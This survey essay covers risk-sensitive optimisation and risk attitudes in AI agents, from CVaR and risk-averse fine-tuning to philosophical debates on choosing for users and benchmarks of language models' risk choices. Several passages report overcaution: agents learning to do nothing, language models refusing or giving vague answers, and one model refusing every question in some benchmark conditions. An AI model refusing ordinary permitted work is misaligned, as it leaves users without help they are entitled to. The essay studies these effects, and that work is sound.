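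NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). One reviewer called the effects "small and noisy" and noted the lack of significance tests. Another asked why a human attitude to risk should make a model fairer. A third doubted that training losses resemble the losses of money that prospect theory describes, wanted evidence that the measure matches human utility, and suggested that CVaR might do the same job. NeurIPS called the paper borderline in its decision summary. The published version includes the comparisons requested in the reviews, with CVaR in the artificial problem and reweighting in the face task. It does not report any test of which model people would prefer, so the claim that the objective matches human preferences still rests on an analogy between training losses and losses of money.

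Copying the weights also copies people's optimism about long shots. Consider a route that takes 34 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. It averages 31.1 minutes, but the curve in these experiments gives the 5-minute trip a weight of 20%, so the route scores 28.2. It scores better than S although it is slower on average and on nine trips in ten. Lee and colleagues give another reason not to imitate human perception. They argue that some disasters happen because people treat a rare event as impossible, and they want algorithms to correct such misperceptions.

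### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a risk measure usually applies to the total reward from a whole episode, such as one complete journey. The common method for CVaR runs many episodes, discards all but the worst fraction q, and trains the agent to do better in those that remain. Mead and colleagues point out that this discards 95% of the episodes when q = 0.05.

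The discarded episodes include those in which the agent found a good strategy. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "blindness to success". In one test environment, an agent crosses a maze in which the shortest path passes a guard who sometimes imposes a large penalty. Early in training, the agent moves almost at random. The few episodes in which it finds the safe path to the goal are among the best, so the algorithm discards them. If the remaining episodes are all equally bad, the algorithm has no differences to learn from and training stops.

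Some researchers therefore begin by training on every episode and gradually narrow the selection. But Mead and colleagues warn that the agent may first learn the strategy that is best on average, which is to walk past the guard, and then never change it. They instead keep every episode and cap its reward, so all results above the cap count the same. They prove that the strategy with the best capped average also has the best CVaR if the cap is set at the edge of the worst fraction of results under the CVaR-optimal strategy. For travel times, this means counting every trip shorter than t as t, which is what the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula does once t is fixed. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training. Mead and colleagues report better results than existing methods in several environments, which they chose because cautious and risk-neutral strategies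 differ clearly in them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still describes wasted samples and blindness to success as obstacles.

Another of their environments shows how much caution can lower average performance. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time maximises her average, at 268 tokens, but gives her a 74% chance of ending with none. If she stakes a quarter of her tokens each time, she averages only 37, but in her worst fifth of games she still averages about 17, slightly more than she started with. The smaller stakes score better on CVaR over the worst fifth, and most people would probably prefer them too.

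### Risk-averse training of language models

These methods suit language models because a rare harmful answer can matter more than many good ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted CVaR to training on human feedback. Their algorithm has the model write a batch of answers and scores them with a reward model. It trains on the whole batch in the early rounds, then gradually drops the better answers until only the worst fraction remains.

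In one task, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative opening passages, the risk-averse model's sentiment score averaged −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training. But perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4, and the average reward, after the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, fell during training. A model with 6 billion parameters showed the same pattern in a single run, with the sentiment score rising from −1.51 to −1.11 and perplexity from 22.1 to 23.0.

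Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off more clearly in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They retrained a small model with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues for several values of q and evaluated each version over different shares of its worst answers. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Share of answers evaluated | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
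|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | Worst fifth | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst four-fifths | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst fifth | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | Worst four-fifths | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst fifth | −0.105 | −0.292 |
| Avoiding toxic text | Worst four-fifths | −0.086 | −0.094 |

With film reviews, the cautious version gained 0.37 on the worst fifth and lost 0.10 on the worst four-fifths, the comparison's closest measure to an average. Scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On the harm and toxicity tasks, the cautious version did better on both the worst fifth and the worst four-fifths. Caution may still have made those answers less useful, because the scores measure only harm or toxicity and a model that gave bland, useless answers could score well.

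As a language model improves, it produces fewer bad answers, so ordinary training has fewer to correct. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They trained a second model to produce answers that the main model might give but that the reward model scores badly, then trained the main model to make those answers less likely. In a toy test with two-token completions of a single prompt, this cut the probability of offensive output far below what ordinary training achieved, with almost no change in average reward.

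In tests with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, lowering the rate of bad answers still reduced the average, but the method generally gave a higher average for the same low rate. Each step takes about twice as much computation. When Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples and stopped well before training had levelled off, ordinary training did better. The models in all three studies are far smaller than today's commercial assistants, so the size of the loss in a large assistant is unknown.

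### Plans that the system reverses midway

A program that uses CVaR can also choose one plan at the start of a journey and a different one halfway through. Suppose the drive begins with a bridge that has a 90% chance of taking 10 minutes to cross and a 10% chance of taking 60. After the bridge, the program chooses between S and R.

Before departure, the worst tenth of journeys consists of all the journeys with a delay on the bridge. These take at least 85 minutes, while a journey with a clear bridge takes at most 70, even with a jam on R. Within that worst tenth, R gives an average of 60 + 28.5 = 88.5 minutes and S gives 90, so the best plan is to take R after a delay. But if the program recalculates CVaR for the rest of the journey after crossing the bridge, R scores 60 and S scores 30, so it switches to S.

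If the program recalculates how to minimize its worst cases every time, it always takes S. Its worst tenth of journeys then averages 90 minutes and its average journey takes 45 minutes, compared with 88.5 and 43.5 minutes if it keeps to R. People with Buchak's risk-weighted preferences face the same difficulty when they make a series of choices.

The entropic measure avoids these reversals because time already spent cancels out of the comparison, as wealth does under CARA. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) cites a proof that, within a broad class of risk measures, only the entropic one gives the same result whether it is applied stage by stage or once to the whole. A designer who uses it has to accept that losing an hour on the bridge won't change the system's attitude to risk afterwards.

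A designer who prefers CVaR can make the system keep to its original plan. Mead and colleagues do this by giving the agent a running total of its rewards, so that it can tell whether the current episode is already one of its worst. The resulting decisions are right by the original standard, but a passenger who considers only the remaining risk may think the car is reckless. After an hour on the bridge, for example, the car takes the route that might jam, because a sure 30 minutes would make the average bad day slightly worse.

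The other remedy is a dynamic risk measure that applies CVaR separately at each stage, working backwards from the end. Such a measure can be time-consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this to mean that if two plans do equally well now and one is at least as good from the next stage on, that plan must also be at least as good today. But the score becomes hard to interpret. Applied to the bridge and then R, dynamic CVaR gives 60 + 60 = 120 minutes, a total that occurs on only one journey in a hundred. Each further stage can make the scenario behind the score rarer. Mead and colleagues note that dynamic CVaR can lead to behaviour that is too cautious or too optimistic.

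### Excessive caution and the choice of parameter

CVaR depends only on the worst fraction of outcomes, so it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose a third route always takes 59 minutes. Its CVaR over the worst tenth is 59, against 60 for R, so a program using CVaR to choose between these two routes would take the 59-minute one every day. The driver's average trip would be 30.5 minutes longer than on R, and only one trip in ten would be shorter, by one minute. None of the other three measures, with the settings used above, gives this result.

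Mixing the two objectives prevents it. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, which for a weight m is

(1 − m) · E[X] + m · CVaR_q(X)

With m = 0.1 and the worst tenth, R scores 31.65. The program still chooses S over R, but it no longer chooses a certain 59 minutes over R. The designer now has to choose both m and q, and S scores better than R whenever m exceeds about 0.05.

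An agent can also become too cautious by learning to do nothing. In the betting game, a player who never bets always keeps her 16 tokens, which is close to the 17 she would get from sensible small bets in the worst fifth of games. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap just above the result of doing nothing, so the agent always has a reason to try for more. For a language model, doing nothing means refusing or giving a vague answer. Liu, Wu and colleagues warn that too much caution can reduce helpfulness and variety in casual conversation and creative writing.

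The choice between S and R also depends on the parameter α. The entropic measure ranks R higher if α is below about 0.022 and S higher if α is above that.

| α per minute | Entropic score of R | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.1 | R |
| 0.05 | 32.8 | S |
| 0.1 | 39.4 | S |

Few drivers could say whether their α is 0.01 or 0.05. The right value also depends on the unit, so a designer who kept 0.05 but recorded travel times in seconds would give R a score of more than 59 minutes. A wrong estimate of how often jams happen can also change the choice. If they happen one time in 20 instead of one in ten, R's entropic score with α = 0.05 falls to 29.3, which is better than S's. CVaR is less sensitive in this example, since S scores better than R for any worst fraction smaller than 70%. In the film-review task, Chaudhary and colleagues found that narrowing the training fraction from the worst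 40% to the worst 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but increased perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Liu, Wu and colleagues doubt that one level of caution suits every application and user, so they trained a single model that takes q as an input. For film reviews, it scored 0.67 on the worst fifth when set to q = 0.2, and 0.90 on the worst four-fifths when set to q = 0.8. Those scores nearly match those of separate models trained for each level, and the extra parameters made the model only about 1% larger. Writing the desired level of caution into the prompt of an untrained model worked much less well. An operator can change the trained model's level of caution after training, but someone still has to choose it.

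## Whose attitude to risk an AI should act on

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two travellers, Pat and Matt, who dislike waiting at the airport equally and dislike missing a flight equally. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt one hour early. An assistant booking taxis for both could copy each one's habit, allow everyone two hours, or use whatever margin its developer thought sensible.

### Three positions and two kinds of agent

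These options match three positions that Clatterbuck and colleagues take from the philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022):

- On the deferential view, whoever chooses for another person should adopt that person's attitude to risk, or the best available estimate of it.
- On the required view, one particular attitude is obligatory, whatever either of them prefers. It might be risk neutrality, or a high degree of caution.
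- On the permissive view, any reasonable attitude will do, including the chooser's own.

Thoma's example is a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment would certainly shorten his life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. He would choose the certain loss. A doctor who defers to him would choose it too, while one who has to be risk neutral would choose the gamble. On the permissive view, the doctor may choose either.

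Clatterbuck and colleagues pair these positions with two models of an AI agent. A proxy represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, so it should defer to the user's attitude to risk and needs a good model of it. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results. Its developer sets its attitude to risk, either to a required standard or somewhere within a reasonable range, and users keep control by choosing among tools with published track records.

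The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and wins. If she was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, she has lost nothing she values. But if she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Deference is easy to justify in the second case because she cares about the risk itself.

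Acting on a user's caution is harder to justify if that caution is only a strategy. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* compares such an attitude to a shopper's habit of taking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which someone shopping for him has no reason to copy. A cautious person might even prefer a bolder representative. Risk attitudes may matter more than lettuce habits, since people can regard caution as part of their character. But a designer who has measured a user's attitude to risk still doesn't know whether the user wants the assistant to share it, and would have to ask separately.

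### A retirement fund, a personal assistant and a reckless driver

None of the three positions works well in every case. Deference is ambiguous in the case of a retirement fund. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing the hypothetical performance of three portfolios from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value of $10,000 | Largest loss |
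|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

A saver who hates to see her balance fall would pick the conservative portfolio. If she most fears being poor at 70, she may be better off with the aggressive one, which ended with more than twice as much. She can have both attitudes at once, and an assistant that defers to her has to choose between them. Requiring risk neutrality would avoid this ambiguity, but it would put everyone in the aggressive portfolio, including people who retire next year and can't wait to recover from a 44% loss. The permissive view lets the company choose any of the three for her. Letting her choose from a menu seems best here, as long as she sees both the returns and the losses first. Experts still limit the menu, which has no all-stock portfolio.

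Deferring to the user's attitude to risk works much better for an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings. Suppose it could send a supplier a blunt message that might win a discount or might end the relationship. The supplier will treat the message as the user's own. If the user would never have taken that risk, the assistant has misrepresented her even if she gets the discount. Booking flights is different because people don't judge her character by when she arrives. A developer could offer several travel assistants and publish how many flights each one misses and how long its users wait.

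The clearest case against pure deference is a self-driving car that copies an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the limit, because it would endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Excluding owners who like risk would not solve the problem, since an owner's caution about one thing can also endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is very risk averse about being late, so her car speeds to give her the best chance of arriving on time. Developers can set firm limits that protect other people and defer to the owner within them, for example on how briskly the car accelerates.

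### When the user's attitude is unknown

New users arrive without a record of choices, so even a proxy needs a default. Lara Buchak, whose risk-weighted expected utility lets people give bad outcomes extra weight, proposes a rule for this in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). Her argument has four premises:

1. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, even when they value the outcomes in the same way.
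2. Someone who chooses for another person should not impose her own attitude on him. If she knows his attitude, she should use it.
3. If she does not know it, she should choose so that he cannot reasonably fault her, whatever his attitude turns out to be.
4. He can reasonably fault her for taking more risk than he would accept, but not for taking less, provided that her caution is itself reasonable.

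Someone choosing for others should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable, because any bolder choice could wrong a person who has that attitude.

Buchak supports the fourth premise with the example of a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in her carpool are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to arrive late because she stopped to repair the belts, even if they would all have preferred to ride without them.

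*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) describes another of Buchak's examples. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. This example is weaker support for her view than it seems. If mild, moderate and intense pain count as 1, 3 and 8, then at even odds ice averages 2 and heat averages 4, so a risk-neutral person would use ice too.

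How cautious the rule makes an AI depends on how much risk aversion counts as reasonable. Mogensen reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the most that is reasonable. With that weighting, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a sixth as much as the improvement itself. If an assistant applied the rule to small sums for a user it knew nothing about, it would refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and gaining $490. Even someone with the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 would take that bet.

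Clatterbuck and colleagues reject the fourth premise. They imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than his client. If her investments fall, she can hardly complain, because her own choices would have made a loss more likely. But she can complain that he denied her a better chance of a high return. Income she never receives would have bought the same things as income she loses. Treating an imposed loss as worse than a denied gain is already strongly risk averse, so the premise assumes the kind of attitude the argument is supposed to justify.

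The reply is convincing for money, but less so for the seatbelts. An injured passenger can be much worse off than a late one, and may never recover, so most people would repair the belts without a rule about other people's risks. A developer might reasonably choose a cautious default for a medical or driving system and a more moderate one for a shopping assistant. In each case, the developer must estimate how much harm each kind of mismatch would do.

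Buchak has since offered another justification. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, she treats a risky choice for one person as a problem of sharing benefits among that person's possible future selves, which favours the worst-off self. Thoma objects that this reasoning seems to require caution even when the chooser knows that the person likes risk, which conflicts with the second premise. In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) proposed a single framework for known and unknown attitudes, based on the same link between risk and distribution.

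Caution can also be the wrong default for people who have only bad options. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for a vulnerable person, even if it has a lower expected utility, when it offers them a chance of a minimally decent life. A defender of expected utility could reply that reaching a minimally decent life is worth a great deal. Either way, an assistant that always protected such a person from further loss could keep them from reaching it.

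### How people choose for others

Buchak and her critics both appeal to intuitions about what people owe one another, but people's actual behaviour is less orderly. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu, which found that people's decisions for others were largely unrelated to their predictions of what those others would choose. People were not consistently more cautious or bolder for others than for themselves, and the direction of the difference varied by setting.

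People therefore don't reliably defer, and they don't habitually follow Buchak's rule. Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids implying that people regularly fail in their obligations when they choose for others. This supports the view only weakly, because people may well be failing. The finding matters more for training, because a system that learned from advisers' decisions for their clients would not reliably learn what the clients wanted, and could be more or less cautious than they are.

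The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that someone choosing for another person may be extra cautious because the chooser has to live with the result. A guardian may reasonably refuse to risk a terrible outcome while she is responsible, even if the person in her care would have taken the risk. Thoma replies that if the choice really is the guardian's, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than that person but not bolder. Bovens's argument is also hard to apply to software. Developers and operators may feel responsible for a bad result and may face lawsuits over it, but a company that makes its product more cautious to avoid lawsuits is protecting itself.

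### One rescue or a hundred

A guardian makes a decision once, while a developer settles in advance how thousands of copies of a program will make it. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent may act for its individual user or whoever would otherwise have made the decision, or it may act for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once. These two groups can reasonably want different behaviour.

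Thoma's example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. All the lives are equally valuable. The team would save more people on average at Accident 2 (1.5), but Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were only 34%, the average at Accident 2 would still be higher, at 1.02 lives, but choosing the certain rescue would seem even easier to defend.

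Now suppose a designer has to make 100 such choices at once, all in the same way and with independent outcomes. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if at most 33 of the 100 attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300. Thoma concludes that insisting on the certain rescue would be unreasonably cautious from the designer's position. The usual practice of maximising an expected score therefore makes sense if AI agents act for designers, but it is much less obviously right if they act for individual users.

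The people who need rescuing would probably side with the designer. Suppose one person can be saved at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, and someone does not know which of the four she will be. She has a 25% chance of survival if the centre always chooses Accident 1 and a 37.5% chance if it always chooses Accident 2. Since she either lives or dies, she should prefer the higher chance, even if she is very cautious. The coordinator's caution keeps him from coming back with nobody, but it doesn't make the victims safer.

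The argument from large numbers has limits, however. With a 34% chance of saving three, always choosing Accident 2 has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy over 100 cases. Reducing that chance to 1% would take roughly 27,000 cases. The cases must also be independent, but copies of one program can all make the same mistake. If the centre's software estimates the chance of saving three at 50% when it is really 30%, always choosing Accident 2 saves an average of 90 people over 100 cases instead of 100, and more cases make a shortfall more certain.

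Thoma sees serious problems either way. If agents copy individual caution, the overall results will almost certainly be worse. If they follow the designer's view, companies or governments will control decisions that individuals used to make, and users may have to live with outcomes they would never have chosen. Saying that users and designers share responsibility does not help, because the program still has to send the team to one accident or the other. In an earlier article, *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), Thoma suggests that the right answer may vary with the context.

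### The repeated bet

The most important context is who receives the total. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a fair coin that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. They suggest that many people would refuse one toss but accept a hundred. The mean is $125 per toss (they mistakenly give $250), so a hundred tosses average $12,500. A person who takes all hundred loses money only if she gets 42 heads or fewer.

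| Number of tosses | Average gain | Chance of losing overall | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 50% | $750 |
| 10 | $1,250 | 38% | $7,500 |
| 100 | $12,500 | 7% | $75,000 |

Paul Samuelson warned against concluding that repeated tosses show it is a mistake to refuse a single toss. As the number of tosses grows, a loss becomes less likely, but the possible losses become larger. With a hundred tosses, there is about a 1% chance of losing $8,500 or more.

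His point can be proved by working backwards. Suppose that a person maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss whatever she had won or lost on earlier tosses. Then she would rather stop after 99 tosses than make the hundredth. By the same reasoning, she prefers 98 tosses to 99, and so on down to none. She must therefore refuse a hundred tosses, even though she would probably come out ahead.

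Whether a real user is like this depends on the form of her caution. The table shows the guaranteed amount that each of three people would value as much as the bet. The second person has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The third values every dollar equally but uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², so she gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of one quarter.

| User | One toss | A hundred tosses |
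|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | $125 | $12,500 |
| CARA, α = 0.0004 per dollar | −$25 | −$2,510 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −$313 | about $7,600 |

The CARA user would pay $2,510 to avoid a package of tosses with an average gain of $12,500. The risk-weighted user dislikes a single toss more than the CARA user does, but values the package highly. An assistant that had only seen a user refuse one toss could not tell which type of user it had. Before accepting a long series of tosses for someone, it needs to ask them about the whole series.

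If a hundred users of an assistant are each offered one toss, the total is still about $12,500 on average and very likely to be positive. But about half the users lose $750, and the winners do not compensate them. The assistant's developer can report an excellent average even though each user has taken a bet she would have refused. Having many bets justifies risk neutrality for a company that bets its own money, or for one user who keeps the total, but not for many users who each bear their own loss.

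Mogensen describes two people who each have a welfare of 5. A coin toss would raise one of them to 11 and reduce the other to 0, so the total is certain to rise from 10 to 11. If both weight the probability of gaining by r(p) = p², each values the toss at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and prefers to keep 5. A designer who considers only the total will toss the coin, even though both people object beforehand.

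Mogensen also raises a difficulty for designers who side with the two people. A system whose effects reach future generations may help determine who will exist, and he argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their individual attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population varies. Deference is therefore a much clearer guide for an assistant with one known user than for a system that plans for a whole society.

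### Correcting a user's caution

Suppose an assistant expects to face a hundred of these bets on behalf of a user who turns down each one. Evidence from riskless gambles suggests that some of her caution may be an error and some a preference. The assistant can show her the likely total, ask whether she wants to treat the bets as a package, or simply start accepting them.

Only accepting the bets without asking the user is clearly paternalistic. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of paternalism as interfering with a person's autonomy, without her consent, because one believes it will benefit her. Explaining that the package has a 7% chance of an overall loss does not interfere with the user's choice if the assistant also tells her how large the loss could be. If she understands the package and still refuses it, she may be like the CARA user, for whom it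 really is unattractive.

If the user consents to the package in advance, the assistant can accept tosses that she would refuse one at a time and still be carrying out her decision. She might also give it a general instruction to be bolder than she is, as some investors do when they hand their savings to a manager. In both cases, she needs to know what she is agreeing to and be able to withdraw.

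Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result the assistant could tell her how likely that result was and ask whether she still wants it to make such decisions. This would help reveal a real mismatch. But asking after every losing toss would lead her to judge each toss separately, which she agreed to avoid. Showing her the running total and the remaining bets alongside the question would reduce that problem.

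Users also need enough time to consider a plan before approving it. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in the United States after alerting its human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this case that a developer cannot transfer responsibility to users by asking them to approve a plan at the last second. An investment assistant that demanded immediate approval would record the user's consent without giving them a chance to think.

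A user's consent covers only risks that are hers to take. Thoma points out that a mandatory setting is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the user. A speed cap that protects pedestrians is therefore not paternalistic, whether or not the car's owner agrees to it. Stopping a saver from putting everything into one cryptocurrency is paternalistic, because the savings are hers. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a human adviser is not allowed to stop a client from doing this but has no duty to help. An AI assistant could also decline to help, and the saver could still buy the currency herself. If every available assistant declined and she had no other way to invest, she would in practice be prohibited from doing so.

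## Measuring and training risk attitudes in language models

A language model that books travel or invests savings has to make risky choices, even if nobody has told it how cautious to be. Its attitude to risk then comes from its training. Researchers can measure that attitude by giving the model the kinds of choices economists offer people, and some have begun to change it deliberately.

### Twenty tokens or nothing

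In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure amount of "tokens", an invented currency, and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and gave each model each of the eleven choices 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it would pick the two options equally often.

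The gamble averages 10 tokens, but Mikaelson and colleagues treat a certainty equivalent of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, probably because the sure amount rises in whole tokens. A risk-neutral model chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, and if it takes the sure amount when offered 10, its estimated switching point is about 9.5.

By this measure, OpenAI's full-size models have become almost risk neutral. For a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would usually take 8 sure tokens over the gamble, while GPT-5.6 would usually gamble. The smaller versions changed less steadily. GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more cautious than GPT-4.1, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within about half a token of neutrality.

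A measured attitude predicts little if it changes with the wording of the question. To test for this, Mikaelson and colleagues reversed the order of the options, changed the answer format, paraphrased the prompt in 37 ways, and added sentences that should not matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. The answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. The certainty equivalent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 when all eleven sure amounts appeared together instead of one at a time. The paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other models, but higher figures mean more spread, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four.

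### Why newer models follow the average

Better arithmetic could explain the drift towards risk neutrality. Early GPT models came closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning first. Both make it easier to work out the gamble's average payoff and compare it with a sure amount.

Arithmetic explains less of a model's choice when the options come with a story. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, and had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average. Most of the older models calculated the average correctly but gave the story more weight. The newer ones more often ignored the story. Among GPT answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. If the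 written reasoning reflects how the models reach their answers, which it may not, part of the newer models' risk neutrality comes from disregarding details that a user might care about.

### Larger sums and realistic stories

Risk neutrality over 20 tokens does not extend to large sums. In another test, each gamble paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times its average payout, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table gives the risk premium as a share of that average.

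| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | under 4% | under 4% |

Sonnet 5 has a risk premium of 24% for an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, so it treats the gamble as worth the same as a sure $7.6 million. Like Holt and Laury's subjects, the four frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise, but less sharply than constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) predicts. An agent with CARA and a 5% premium on a gamble averaging $10 would have a 33% premium on one averaging $100. A company that tests an assistant on $1,000 before giving it a large portfolio could therefore find it more cautious than expected.

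Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios. Most models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one, the manager of a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 chose the sure return, despite its lower average, because the fund owes fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. This reasoning applies Bernoulli's argument for a curved utility function to the fund's circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became cautious in this scenario.

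Some of the measured caution may not reflect risk aversion. In another scenario, an AI system chooses between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. The certainty-equivalent method assumes that more of the good is better, so a model that prefers less autonomy looks extremely risk averse. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on each good.

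The main analysis excludes the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many questions. It refused every question in some conditions where it had to choose for itself, and up to a third of the questions in some sets of bare gambles. A refusal does not select the safe option, although the paper describes the refusals as more extreme risk aversion. Opus 5.5 also refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did, a difference that no attitude to risk explains.

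### Choosing for a person

The same token gamble can show whether a model treats a user's risks like its own. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for another AI, and for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. Five were more cautious when choosing for the human.

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
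| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B made no clear distinction. When the researchers told the models that each token was worth $10 to the human, Gemini and Sonnet became more cautious, but GPT-5.6 Sol still did not change.

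Kimi K3 and Opus 5 move in the direction most people would want. But the prompt included no information about the human, so the models were estimating an average person. An assistant that makes the same allowance for caution with every user will suit some much better than others.

### Models vary less than people

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people on three tasks: steering a drone in wind, assigning priority to emergency patients and investing money. In each task, participants rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose among actions ranging from cautious to bold. The researchers fitted a curve relating the action to the rating. This separates attitude from perception, because two participants who see the same danger but act differently must have different attitudes to risk.

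Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution on all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's, but six models would normally cover a smaller range than 100 people even if both groups varied equally, and errors in measuring each person can widen the human range. All six models are older than the newest ones Mikaelson and colleagues tested. The narrower range still agrees with their finding that newer models from four of the seven families gave nearly the same neutral answers in almost every scenario.

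Clatterbuck and colleagues suggested giving users control by letting them choose among off-the-shelf tools with published track records, but this helps only if the tools differ, and these models' risk attitudes fall in a narrow band. Suppose a user values every token equally but gives an even chance of an improvement a weight of only a quarter, as Buchak's theory permits. She would accept 5 sure tokens in place of the gamble, so she would prefer a sure 6. All nine models, choosing for a human, would usually take the gamble instead. A user who enjoys risk would find no match either, because none of the models was clearly risk-seeking when choosing for a person.

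However, a written description can change these default attitudes. Dhoot and colleagues described an agent with CARA and α = 0.01 per dollar in the prompts of four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On gambles with medium to astronomical stakes, the models picked the option such an agent would want 10% to 44% of the time without a description, and 85% to 88% of the time with the most successful descriptions. Training Gemma-4-31B on a description of a risk-seeking agent also raised its endorsement of a set of risk-seeking statements from 51% to 96%.

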